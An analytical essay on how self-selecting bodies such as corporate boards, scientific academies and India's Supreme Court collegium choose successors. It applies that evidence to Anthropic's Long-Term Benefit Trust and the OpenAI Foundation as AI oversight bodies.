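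An earlier version of the paper, Siniscalchi and Veronesi's *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (2020), also considers an affirmative action rule requiring evaluators to accept equal numbers from M and F, though they still judge candidates by their own strengths. The rule makes the groups equal by definition, but it also preserves both kinds of researcher because it changes who does the judging. In the example, theorists would make up about 72% of the first newcomers instead of 80%, and their share would keep falling towards half.

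A rule about strengths would work faster than one about sex. If evaluators had to accept as many data analysts as theorists, the first newcomers would be balanced by both sex and strength. But strengths are much harder to record than sex. A body's members must know which strengths it lacks before they can reserve places for them, and they are the people least likely to notice.

Hiding a candidate's group changes nothing in this model, because the evaluators already ignore it. Bagues and Pérez Villadóniga argue that hiding it can even do harm. An evaluator who cannot judge a paper's economic idea has to assume that it is average. If women's papers tend to have stronger ideas, an evaluator who knows this can correct the assumption only if they also know the author's sex. This applies only when the evaluator's beliefs about the groups are accurate, which is a demanding condition.

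The 2026 version of the model leaves out affirmative action, and its recommendations are to change how evaluators judge. Journals could give referees strict guidelines and restrict them to a few aspects of a paper, because the imbalance grows with the number of qualities on which a referee can demand a match. They could also ask young researchers to help evaluate, because selection has not yet narrowed the range of strengths among newcomers. A board could similarly ask outsiders to score candidates, provided that its members do not choose only outsiders who share their idea of a good trustee.

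## Co-optation: what happens when the chosen become the choosers

A self-selecting body gives each new member a vote on the next vacancy, so a preference for similar people can reinforce itself. How long that preference keeps the original majority in place depends largely on whether newcomers gain any influence over later choices.

Suppose a board has five trustees, all of type A, which could stand for a profession or a political outlook. Half of the candidate pool is type A and half is type B. Trustees leave one at a time, at random. A neutral board draws each successor at random from the pool. A copying board fills 80% of vacancies by picking one of the four remaining trustees at random and appointing someone of the same type, perhaps because it asks that trustee for a name. It fills the other 20% at random from the pool. On a majority-led board, the type that held the majority before the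 trustee left picks its own type 90% of the time.

Call A's share of the board, minus its 50% share of the pool, the excess of A. It starts at 50 percentage points. On the neutral and copying boards, its average value after *n* replacements is

50 × (1 − *q* ÷ 5)ⁿ

where *q* is the share of successors who come from the pool at random. On the neutral board *q* is 1, and the excess halves in about 3 replacements. On the copying board *q* is 0.2, and halving takes about 17. A copied successor leaves the mix unchanged on average, so only one successor in five moves the board towards the pool. Copying delays the change but doesn't alter where it leads.

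Majority preference nearly locks the change out:

| Board | Average replacements until the first B joins | Average replacements until A loses its majority |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 10 |
| Copying | 10 | 36 |
| Majority-led | 10 | 272 |

When all five members are As, the copying board and the majority-led board each pick a B 10% of the time. They differ once a B has joined. On the copying board, the next successor may resemble the new B, so if an A then leaves, the chance that a B takes the seat rises to 30%. With two Bs on the board, it is 50%. On the majority-led board, the chance stays at 10% until Bs outnumber As. When the As lead by three to two, the next change in the mix is six times as likely to give the As a fourth seat as to give the Bs a majority. If the Bs do take over, they keep their majority for about 227 replacements on average.

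In real bodies, this many replacements can take decades. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that the boards of the largest American companies appointed 364 new independent directors in the past year, out of 5,204, which is about 7%, or 0.7 per board. At this rate, an excess on a ten-member board would halve in about 9 years with neutral choice and about 49 years with copying. Low turnover can therefore preserve an old majority even when the incumbents have no preference.

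The near lock-in also depends on there being only two types. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) instead gives each member an opinion between 0 and 1. Two random candidates apply at a time, and each member votes for the one whose opinion is closer to their own. If a majority decides and the group keeps growing, the winner is always the candidate closer to the median member. If the median starts at 0.1, few candidates are that extreme, so about 82% of newcomers will have opinions above the median and pull it upwards. Wherever the group starts, its median ends up in the middle of the pool, even though members always vote for the candidate more like themselves.

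If admission requires unanimity, a growing group admits increasingly extreme people at both ends of the scale, because all the members prefer the same candidate only when both candidates are near the same end.

For groups of fixed size, Alon and colleagues let a hostile outsider choose which member came up for renewal and who challenged them. On a board of trustees with opinions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, the trustee at 1 might face a challenger at 4.8. The trustees at 3, 4 and 5 are closer to the challenger, who wins by three votes to one. Under simple majority rule, the outsider can repeat such contests to move the committee as far as they like, even though every member votes sincerely for the more similar candidate. Requiring even one vote more than a simple majority limits how far the committee can drift. Above a threshold of three-quarters, however, some committees have a member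 who can never lose their seat. For a small board, control of the shortlist may therefore matter more than the trustees' own preferences.

### Company boards

Shareholders formally elect the directors of an American company, but the sitting board nominates the candidates and shareholders almost always approve them. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling (2022), in *Director Appointments*, studied 9,801 appointments between 2003 and 2014. They found that 69% of new directors had an earlier professional tie to the board, although people with such ties made up only 13% of potential candidates.

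The working version of the paper, Cai, Nguyen and Walkling's *Director Appointments*, covers 9,923 appointments. A candidate has a direct tie if they once worked, as an executive or a director, at the same company as a board member. An indirect tie runs through one other person. Of the new directors, 29% had a direct tie to the board, though a typical board had such ties with only 0.4% of potential candidates.

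The 13% figure exaggerates the preference because the pool behind it is all 206,414 people whom a commercial database had ever listed as directors, many of whom would never be realistic candidates for a given seat. In this pool, a connected person was about 15 times as likely to get the seat as an unconnected one. Cai and colleagues also made a narrower comparison, with people who joined the boards of similar-sized companies in the same metropolitan area within a year of the appointment, and so were evidently able and willing to serve. In that pool, boards chose 8.2% of the connected candidates and 4.9% of the unconnected ones, a ratio of about 1.7. After allowing for other differences, a tie raised a candidate's odds by 64%.

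The narrower pool may understate the preference a little. Everyone in it had won a seat somewhere, often through their own connections, so it includes few poorly connected people. Even in this pool, boards evidently favour people they have worked with, since a direct tie multiplied the odds by more than five, while an indirect tie raised them by only about a fifth.

Ties can also help candidates who differ from the existing members. Cai and colleagues listed 27 kinds of experience, such as law, marketing and military service, and counted how many each candidate would bring that the board lacked. Each new kind lowered the candidate's odds of being chosen by about 20%, which suggests that boards prefer familiar backgrounds. A tie partly offset this disadvantage. Among candidates with an unfamiliar kind of experience, connected ones had 30% higher odds than unconnected ones, and among candidates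 from a different industry the figure was 56%. A tie raised a woman's odds of joining an all-male board by 32%. Among candidates without a tie, being a woman made no significant difference to the odds of joining such a board.

Kanter's argument can explain this pattern, since directors have less need for a candidate to resemble them when they have already worked with that person. The candidate's own choice may matter too, since a woman might be more willing to join an all-male board if she knows and trusts someone on it. If either explanation is right, a rule against appointing acquaintances could make a board less varied, because the unconnected people it chose instead would probably be more like the existing directors in career and industry.

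Newcomers can also affect which bodies later newcomers join. *The dynamics of diversity on corporate boards* (2024) reports that a board's chance of appointing a woman depended on the share of women already on it and, less strongly, on their share at connected companies. Some boards could therefore change quickly while others hardly changed, even as the total number of women directors rose. But boards with more women may have been keener to appoint women from the start.

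Investors' reactions offer a rough test of whether appointing friends to a board harms the company. A simple comparison could mislead, because a poorly run company may be more likely both to appoint friends and to disappoint investors. Cai and colleagues therefore used deaths and mergers at other companies, which shrank or enlarged a board's circle of contacts for reasons unrelated to its performance. On average, share prices did not change significantly when a board appointed a connected candidate. They rose at complex companies and in fast-changing markets, where directors most need to work together smoothly. They fell by an estimated 1.3% when the tie was to the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

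Shareholders were somewhat less forgiving when they voted. In the working version, support was about 3.4 percentage points lower for connected directors in general, and ties to the chief executive reduced it more than ties to other directors. Share prices and votes both reflect what investors expect, which may differ from how well the board later performs. A 2014 study by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, which Cai and colleagues cite, looked more directly at performance and found that boards monitored the chief executive less as the share of directors appointed during that person's tenure rose. Members who owe their seats to the person they supervise may be a greater danger to a supervising body than members who know one another.

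### Women in scientific academies

Academies elect several people a year in each field, and hundreds of members may vote, so no newcomer has much influence alone. *Gender gaps at the academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023) examines elections from 1960 to 2019 to the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the two leading academies in the United States.

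The lists of nominees are secret, so the researchers had to build their own candidate pool. For psychology, economics and mathematics, they identified the 13 to 16 journals in which academy members had published their most cited work. They counted everyone with at least one article in those journals who was not yet a member as a possible candidate. This pool included more than 92% of the people the academies elected. The researchers then compared men and women with similar numbers of publications and citations in the same year.

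In the 1960s and 1970s, women seem to have been less likely to win election than men with similar records. In psychology they were about half as likely, though so few people won in those years that the evidence is only suggestive. The National Academy elected no woman in mathematics until 1975 and none in economics until 1989. By the 2010s the gap had reversed. Women were about 3.7 times as likely as men with similar records to win election in psychology, and about 8.3 times as likely in economics. They also had a large advantage in mathematics.

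A change in the pool of candidates cannot explain the reversal. In economics, women were still less than 5% of researchers with 15 or more articles in the leading journals, roughly the output of a typical new member. Yet by the end of the period they made up about 30% of the economists elected to the National Academy and 55% of those elected to the American Academy.

Most of the voters were men. In the mid-2010s only 219 of the National Academy's 2,113 members were women, according to *Women in evolution*. A simple preference for one's own sex would have kept women out, so the claim that members prefer people like themselves fails, at least for sex, in recent elections to these two academies. Kanter's argument predicted that academicians would have little need to choose similar people, but it does not explain why they would favour women.

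Card and colleagues offer two explanations. Members may have wanted to make up for past exclusion, which would explain why the advantage was smaller in psychology, where women were already a large part of the field and needed less help to win a similar share of places. Or members may have thought that publication records understated women's work, because journals held women to a higher standard or other researchers cited them less. For this to explain the whole advantage, members would have had to treat a woman's publications and citations as if both were 73% higher in psychology, 104% higher in economics and 245% higher in mathematics. Some undercounting is plausible, but 245% is hard to believe, especially since the advantage grew over decades in which barriers to women probably fell.

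The academies may still reproduce themselves in other respects. A researcher's chance of election rose roughly in proportion to their citations, and the voters had won election with highly cited work. As in Siniscalchi and Veronesi's model, a body can become more mixed by sex while still rewarding the strengths of its founders.

The reversal is not universal either. In China, women were 13 of the 103 biomedical scientists (12.6%) who joined the country's two main academies between 2015 and 2024, according to *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China*. This is almost exactly their share of those elected in earlier years. The figures do not include the candidate pool, so they support only the claim that new members resemble earlier ones.

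*Underrepresentation of women in the senior levels of Brazilian science* compares members of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences with something like a pool of candidates, the holders of the country's senior research scholarships. Women were 14% of the academy, half their share among the scholarship holders. But the academy's members include people elected decades ago, when fewer women were eligible, so women's share of the membership could still lag behind their share of the scholarships even if recent elections were even-handed.

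### Judges who choose judges

In India, the Chief Justice and the four longest-serving Supreme Court judges, known as the collegium, select the court's new members. But the constitution gives the power of appointment to the President, who acts on the government's advice and consults the Chief Justice. *From Executive Appointment to the Collegium System* (Chandra, Hubbard and Kalantry, 2018) describes how the court changed this. In 1981 it held that the government's view prevailed if the government and the Chief Justice disagreed. In 1993 it reversed itself, ruling that "consultation" required the Chief Justice's agreement and that the Chief Justice had to consult senior colleagues. If the government objects to a candidate and the collegium repeats its recommendation, the government must accept it.

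Because India switched from one system to the other, researchers can compare the judges each produced. Chandra and colleagues did this for appointments from 1970 to March 2018:

| Characteristic of new judges | Government appointments, before the collegium | Collegium appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Had been chief justice of a High Court | 53% | 86% |
| Average age | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Hindu | 79% | 84% |
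| Women | 1% (1 judge) | 4% (5 judges) |
| From the Scheduled Castes, who historically suffered "untouchability" | 4% (3 judges) | 1% (1 judge) |

The clearest change is the rise in former High Court chief justices, which is far too large to be chance and remains after allowing for trends over time. The differences in religion, sex and caste are not statistically significant. Governments appointed hardly any women or Scheduled Caste judges before 1993, and the collegium appointed hardly any afterwards. Co-optation therefore cannot be the main reason the court has so few of either.

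An unchanged share might still be a sign of bias, though, because the number of eligible women was growing. Chandra and colleagues point out that women's share of lawyers in Delhi rose from 8% in the 1980s to 22% in the 1990s. But most of the women who began to practise in the 1990s were still too young in 2018. Someone who started at 25 in that decade would have been between 43 and 52, while the collegium's appointees were nearly 60 on average.

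The collegium mostly chooses from High Court chief justices, so they are a better measure of the pool. Only 12 of the 242 chief justices since 1993 were women. The collegium promoted 25% of these women and 36% of the men, a gap that could easily be chance with so few women. If it had promoted all 12, women would still have made up only about a tenth of its appointments. The low share of women looks like a pool effect, but senior Supreme Court judges help to create it because they also choose the High Court chief justices.

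Judges may also have similar careers because of a selection rule rather than a preference for similar people. When the court created the collegium, it said that length of service as a High Court judge should normally decide who joined the court. A judge who follows this rule will mostly choose people with long High Court careers, even if they would prefer someone quite different.

Seniority also determines who chooses. The court did not publish a list of collegium members, so in *Unveiling India's Supreme Court Collegium* (2023), Tripathy worked out who sat on each collegium from October 1993 to September 2021, using dates of service, information requests and interviews with 20 former members. A judge who joins the Supreme Court late may retire before becoming senior enough for a place, so a small delay in appointing someone can deprive them of any influence over later appointments.

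Of the 71 people who served on the collegium in that period, four were women. They took part in 16 of the 144 appointments that Tripathy attributes to it, and none of the 16 went to a woman. This could be chance, since women received 9 of the 144 appointments, and 16 appointments made at that rate would include no woman about 36% of the time.

The caste figures need similar caution. Tripathy notes that the collegium appointed nine judges from disadvantaged castes, six of them when it had at least one member from such a caste. But collegiums with such a member made roughly half of all appointments, so six out of nine could easily be chance. K. G. Balakrishnan, the most influential member of all, came from the Scheduled Castes and took part in 29 appointments, none of which went to a judge from the Scheduled Castes.

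The evidence is stronger for professional background. Judges who began in the lower courts, rather than as advocates, were 11% of everyone ever appointed to the Supreme Court but only 5% of the collegium's choices. Former advocates also dominated the collegium. A preference for people like themselves would produce this gap, but so could the seniority rule, because people who rise through the lower courts usually reach a High Court later in life.

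The collegium sometimes seeks diversity. In its recommendations one July, it openly weighed region and sex, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Has the Supreme Court Collegium's Focus Shifted to Diversity and Inclusion?* It recommended one judge partly because the court had no one from the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The court has long balanced regions, which probably explains why its regional make-up roughly matches India's population, but it has no equally firm habit of balancing the sexes. UCF Global Perspectives (2025) reports that Justice B. V. Nagarathna objected when the collegium chose a man, Justice Pancholi, over at least three more senior women, but the appointment went ahead.

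### The defence from independence

Parliament tried to end the system in 2014. It created a commission of six people: the Chief Justice, two other senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice would together choose the eminent persons, at least one of whom had to be a woman or come from a disadvantaged caste or a religious minority. Any two members could block an appointment.

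In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the commission. It held that judicial independence is part of the basic structure of the constitution, which Parliament may not amend, and that the new procedure opened the way to political influence. Judges would have held only half the seats, and the law minister could have blocked their choice with the support of one other member. The government is often a party to cases before the Supreme Court, so a judge who hoped for promotion would have had a reason to please it. A body that checks the powerful can protect its independence by choosing its own members, even if they become more alike.

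This fear had some basis in history. As early as 1958, India's Law Commission complained that ministers had pushed through some appointments. But Chandra and colleagues also report that between 1983 and 1993, only 7 of 547 appointments to the Supreme Court and High Courts went ahead without the Chief Justice's agreement. That could mean that governments rarely abused their power, or that Chief Justices mostly proposed names they expected the government to accept.

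The court was also deciding whether its own senior members should keep their power, and a closure theorist would look for self-interest in such a decision. The judges may have been entirely sincere, like Weber's craftsmen who wanted both good shoes and high prices. But the court preserved more than the argument for independence justifies. That argument gives a reason to deny the government a veto, but it doesn't explain why retired judges, legal scholars or other outsiders with no stake in the cases should have no vote, or why the collegium should not have to publish its criteria.

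In practice the collegium has never been fully independent of the government, which can leave a name pending for months or years. The Centre for Law & Policy Research's *Response to the Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges and Lawyers* (2026), a submission from an Indian group that campaigns for more women judges, says that some candidates have withdrawn after such delays. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Agrees To List Plea To Fix Timeline For Centre* (2026) reports that a petition to impose deadlines on the government had been waiting for a hearing since 2018.

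According to *Judges appointing judges is a myth* (Choudhury, 2026), Justice Dipankar Datta of the Supreme Court said in September 2026 that the phrase "judges appoint judges" is a myth. He pointed to the government's part in vetting candidates and criticised the government for clearing only some of the collegium's names. *Hope Present Collegium Makes Proper Choices In Future* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports his complaint that the collegium was avoiding a confrontation over this. *Recommended, reiterated, rearranged* (Hindustan Times, 2026) similarly concludes that judges now recommend and somebody else decides. If so, the present system has part of the weakness that the court saw in the commission, since the government can delay a name without having to defend its reasons.

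### What outside scrutiny changed

Shareholders have had little direct effect on who sits on company boards. Cai and colleagues cite a set of 13,384 director elections, of which only four were contested. In 2009, 93 directors failed to win half the votes cast, but none lost their seat. Wider pressure to appoint women and ethnic minorities seems to have had more effect, but some of that effect has faded. According to Spencer Stuart, women were 32% of new directors at the largest American companies in 2016, 43% in 2021 and 29% in 2026. Black directors were 33% of new appointments in 2021 and 4% in 2026.

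Over the last year, the share of boards reporting a policy of including people from diverse groups among the candidates fell from 58% to 12%, though some boards may have kept the practice and stopped reporting it. The policy had not been enough to sustain women's share of new directors, which had already dropped to 38% in 2025, when most boards still reported having the policy.

Having women on boards did not keep up the number of women appointed. Women held 34% of all seats in 2026 but received a smaller share of that year's appointments. One possible reason is that boards increasingly chose active or retired chief executives, who rose from 30% to 37% of new directors, and only 48 of these companies' current chief executives are women.

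In the American academies, the change went further and lasted longer. A 2007 report from the National Academies asked honorary societies to review how they nominated and elected members, because so few were women. The report may have contributed to the sharp rise in economics and mathematics that began around 2010, but Card and colleagues estimate that women in all three fields already had some advantage over men with similar records in the 1990s. The advantage was also statistically indistinguishable between the two academies, although they have separate procedures. Members, who kept all of their power to choose, were therefore probably influenced more by attitudes across the academic world than by any change to one academy's rules.

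In India, criticism has changed what the public knows about the collegium more than it has changed whom the collegium appoints. After the 2015 ruling, the court invited suggestions for reform, and since October 2017 it has published the collegium's resolutions, which often give only general reasons. In 2018, the collegium called a candidate who was 42nd in seniority more deserving than every other High Court judge, without saying why. Tripathy notes that from October 2019 the resolutions no longer named the members who made the decision. Chief Justice Surya Kant has defended the process as rigorous and said that much of the criticism comes from people who don't understand it, according to LiveLaw's *Collegium Faces Casual Criticism From Those Unaware Of How Judiciary Functions* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check whether the process is rigorous while the published reasons stay so general.

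Three women joined the Supreme Court on a single day in August 2021, bringing the total in its history to eleven. The Centre for Law & Policy Research still counted eleven in January 2026, so the collegium had added none in more than four years. Women made up 14% of High Court judges, but only one of the 33 sitting Supreme Court judges was a woman.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court went further and published the caste, sex and family ties of the people it had approved as High Court judges since November 2022. Outsiders can use this data to test the resemblance claim and to look for the nepotism that critics allege. To test whether the judges prefer people like themselves, they would also need the names that the High Courts proposed and the Supreme Court rejected, which the court did not publish.

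## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: an AI oversight body that elects its successors

India's Supreme Court defended co-optation as a way to keep judges independent of a government that often has cases before them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a similar reason for letting the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect their own successors. The trust is an oversight body, a group that checks the people who build or run an AI system. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors.

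When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that company directors normally have reason to please only the stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain over their terms with a company, but the general public cannot, even though a dangerous AI system might harm people who have never dealt with its maker. Anthropic therefore wanted most of its directors to answer partly to people who would not profit from ignoring such harms.

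### What the trustees control

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove some directors but has almost no financial value. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. All three advised Anthropic as outside lawyers when it designed the trust. The board now has seven seats, and the trustees fill four.

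The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders and receive notice before certain major actions. They can also ask for information, which the company may withhold to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the company's stock market filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic and its lawyers mention only a right to notice, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trustees as able to block important decisions. If they have no veto, trustees who objected to a decision would probably have to work through the directors they had appointed, or replace them.

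Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trustees keep their majority of board seats, while the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trustees and the founders can therefore fill the whole board between them, however many shares the public buys. If most of the founders still involved cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of ordinary stockholders, according to Popular AI.

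Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust is supposed to be independent of management, but its control of the board has made it easier for management to help nominate directors.

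To keep their majority, the trustees also have to fill their seats. In April 2026, according to a forum comment by Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, more than four months later. They still controlled a majority of the seats, but had appointed only three of the six serving directors. Under the company charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

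### How the trust fills its own seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new members. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the trustees make the final decision. Trustees serve one-year terms. When Ben Bernanke joined in 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service.

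Morley and colleagues compare the trust's selection rule to a hospital board's. If stockholders elected the trustees, the trustees would have the same reason to please them that ordinary directors have. If the chief executive appointed them, the person being supervised would choose the supervisors. Letting trustees choose their successors avoids both problems. The designers added the duty to consult because they also wanted the trustees to work closely with the company, and they made terms short so that trustees would regularly reassess one another.

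The short terms could make the trust either more or less open to outsiders. Trustees who can drop a colleague after a year have less reason than Kanter's managers to fear an unfamiliar one. But a majority can use the same annual vote to remove a dissenter. On the majority-led board in the earlier calculation, an outsider who got in kept the seat until chance removed them, whereas an outsider on this trust would need the majority's support again within a year. Nothing public suggests that the trustees have used the vote to remove a dissenter.

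### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Joined | Occupation when appointed | Chosen by | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | Anthropic's board | By July 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Anthropic's board | January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Anthropic's board | Still serving |
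| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety | Anthropic's board | By July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | Anthropic's board | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Serving trustees | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court judge | Serving trustees | August 2026 |
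| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Economist at the Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar | Still serving |
| Chris Stubbs | October 2026 | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke | Still serving |

The last two rows list every serving trustee as a chooser, on the assumption that all of them took part. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs took one of two empty seats. Anthropic appears to have announced no further change by early December 2026, which leaves four trustees and one vacancy.

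Five trustees left in about three years, so roughly a third of the seats emptied each year, compared with about 7% on the boards of the largest American companies. By July 2026 Shah was the only founding trustee left, and the other two people who could vote on Bernanke had been chosen by existing trustees. Slow turnover therefore cannot explain any similarity among the current trustees.

### Like the trustees or like the company

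The newer trustees have different occupations from the founding trustees and from one another. Three of the five founding trustees ran charities, one ran a policy institute and one did research on AI safety. Since 2025 the trust has added a national security expert, a lawyer and former judge, an economist and a physicist. If the trustees had looked only for their own strengths, they would probably have chosen more people who run charities.

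The newcomers are otherwise quite alike. All four are men who have held senior posts at prominent American institutions, among them Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment. They have also all worked for or advised the US government. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, Cuéllar served three presidential administrations, and Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology. The trust has had no women since Bahl's term ended.

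Four appointments are too few to show whether the trustees prefer people who have worked for or advised the government or whether most of the realistic candidates have that background. If 80% of those candidates had it, trustees with no preference would pick four in a row about 41% of the time. Trustees who were twice as likely to pick any given candidate with that background as any given candidate without it would do so about 62% of the time. The same figures apply to picking four men in a row if men make up 80% of the pool.

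The trust's rules also narrow the pool of candidates, whatever the trustees prefer. Trustees can have no financial stake in Anthropic, a rule meant to protect their independence. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that build it or own shares in them, so the rule may exclude a good deal of technical knowledge and leave the trust choosing among academics, former officials, and heads of charities and think tanks.

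Because the company chose the first trustees and has a say in later appointments, successors could come to resemble Anthropic's leaders rather than the trustees who elect them. None of the four successors built AI systems or founded a technology company, as Anthropic's leaders did, but their fields match the company's growing interests. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had long believed that democracies should keep the lead in responsible AI development. Fontaine said that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had convinced him that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Bernanke will help oversee the company and also contribute to its economic research. Daniela Amodei said that Stubbs's honesty, rigour and commitment to the truth were "the values we want shaping the future of this technology".

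Sensible trustees might have chosen the same fields without prompting, since AI affects security, the economy and science. Companies also praise almost everyone they welcome, so the compliments are poor evidence of how the trustees chose. A trustee whom the chief executive had opposed, or who had publicly criticised Anthropic before joining, would be stronger evidence of independence. Neither the company nor the trustees have published the advice its leaders gave when consulted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have ever gone against it.

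The trustees' appointments to the board are a little more informative, because choosing directors is their main power. Their appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who Anthropic said shared its conviction that AI could greatly improve health care. An ordinary large company might well have picked the same people, so the trustees have not obviously used their independence to appoint directors whom stockholders would not have chosen. That does not make the appointees bad at the job, and Narasimhan has long experience of getting new medicines through a strict regulator.

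### A trustee who joined the company

In August 2026, about seven months after joining the trust, Cuéllar left it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. About a month before he left, he had been one of three trustees who could vote on Bernanke. He now leads the company's policy work and its relations with governments. Anthropic said the trustees would choose his successor by their normal process.

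Like an Indian judge hoping for promotion, a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its leaders. The ban on holding equity while serving does not remove that reason. There is no sign that Cuéllar acted on such a hope. When he was appointed in January, Anthropic (2026) said that he planned to return to Stanford that summer to run two academic programmes. But later trustees now know that the move is possible. A waiting period between leaving the trust and working for the company would weaken the temptation and still let trustees choose their successors.

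The move also suggests that the trustees and the company have similar ideas of a good candidate, since the company's leaders wanted to work with someone the trustees had picked to help oversee them. But this is only one case, and many employers would want a former judge who has served three administrations.

### Too strong or too weak

Critics disagree about whether the trust has too much power or too little. Kahn reports the complaint that the trust and the founders' special share together leave public stockholders with little influence over the company's direction. Other critics think the trustees' position is fragile. Under Anthropic's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the trustees gained seats. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, because the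 structure was an experiment and experiments of this kind rarely go right the first time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that stockholders could use the provision to overrule or abolish the trust whenever it got in their way.

The November listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can now do so if the employees, who have a special class of voting stock, join them. Outside investors would find this coalition harder to control, but it consists entirely of people the trust exists to check. Trustees who know that the founders and staff can overrule them also have a reason to elect colleagues whom the founders trust. The trust could then grow more like the company even though nobody at the company votes on new trustees.

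Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership record supports this. In its October filing, Anthropic still described the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But Christiano, who has left, has been the only trustee whose main work at the time of appointment was AI safety research. The four who remain have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics.

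Whether this does harm depends on what the trustees have to judge. Their task is to decide whether the directors they appoint are taking catastrophic risks seriously. They do not need to test AI models themselves, and they can ask the company for information and resources. A trustee who has run a central bank through a financial crisis may be better than a researcher at telling when executives are playing down a risk. On technical questions, however, the trustees may depend heavily on experts from the company they oversee. Nobody has a good measure of how well the trust does its work, so the claim that this does harm remains untested.

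The trustees' choices will matter more if so many founders leave that the founders' special share lapses. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

Critics have also objected to secrecy. In early October 2026, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement, which might limit whom the trustees can appoint as directors, was public. Two weeks later, the article in Bilanz also complained about undisclosed rules. Anthropic partly answered these complaints on 26 October, when it filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement.

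The published rules do not show how the trustees apply them. When Anthropic announced the appointments of Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke, it did not name any other candidates or say how the trustees had voted. It also did not disclose whether the new trustees had earlier professional ties to the old ones, although such ties strongly predicted who joined company boards. Anthropic could publish these ties, along with anonymous figures on the occupations and sex of shortlisted candidates, without embarrassing anyone who was not chosen. After ten or fifteen appointments, outsiders could start to see whether the trustees were choosing people like themselves or people like the company's founders.

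### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has a similar structure, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation. Like Anthropic's trustees, the nonprofit's directors have traditionally elected new members themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that compares the two arrangements and concludes that Anthropic's is preferable, but that neither company has resolved the tension between its mission and its investors.

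The main difference the paper identifies is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust's control. At OpenAI, some of the outside pressure comes instead from public officials, who do not own shares in the company. OpenAI made an agreement about its structure with state attorneys general in October 2025, and one critic told Fortune that the company might ask them to modify the agreement if the structure hurt its stock market listing.

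## Would an AI oversight group reproduce itself? The argument premise by premise

Imagine a permanent group of five people who can direct a very powerful AI system or shut it down, and who elect a successor whenever one of them leaves. No such group exists yet. Anthropic's trust is the nearest thing, but its trustees choose company directors and do not control the AI themselves. The argument that such a group would reproduce itself, and oversee the AI worse as a result, therefore has to borrow its evidence from other kinds of body. It has five premises:

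1. Merit for the post is hard to judge in advance.
2. A seat carries power worth guarding.
3. For one or both of these reasons, incumbents lean on likeness when they choose successors.
4. The likeness lasts through many replacements.
5. The likeness makes the oversight worse.

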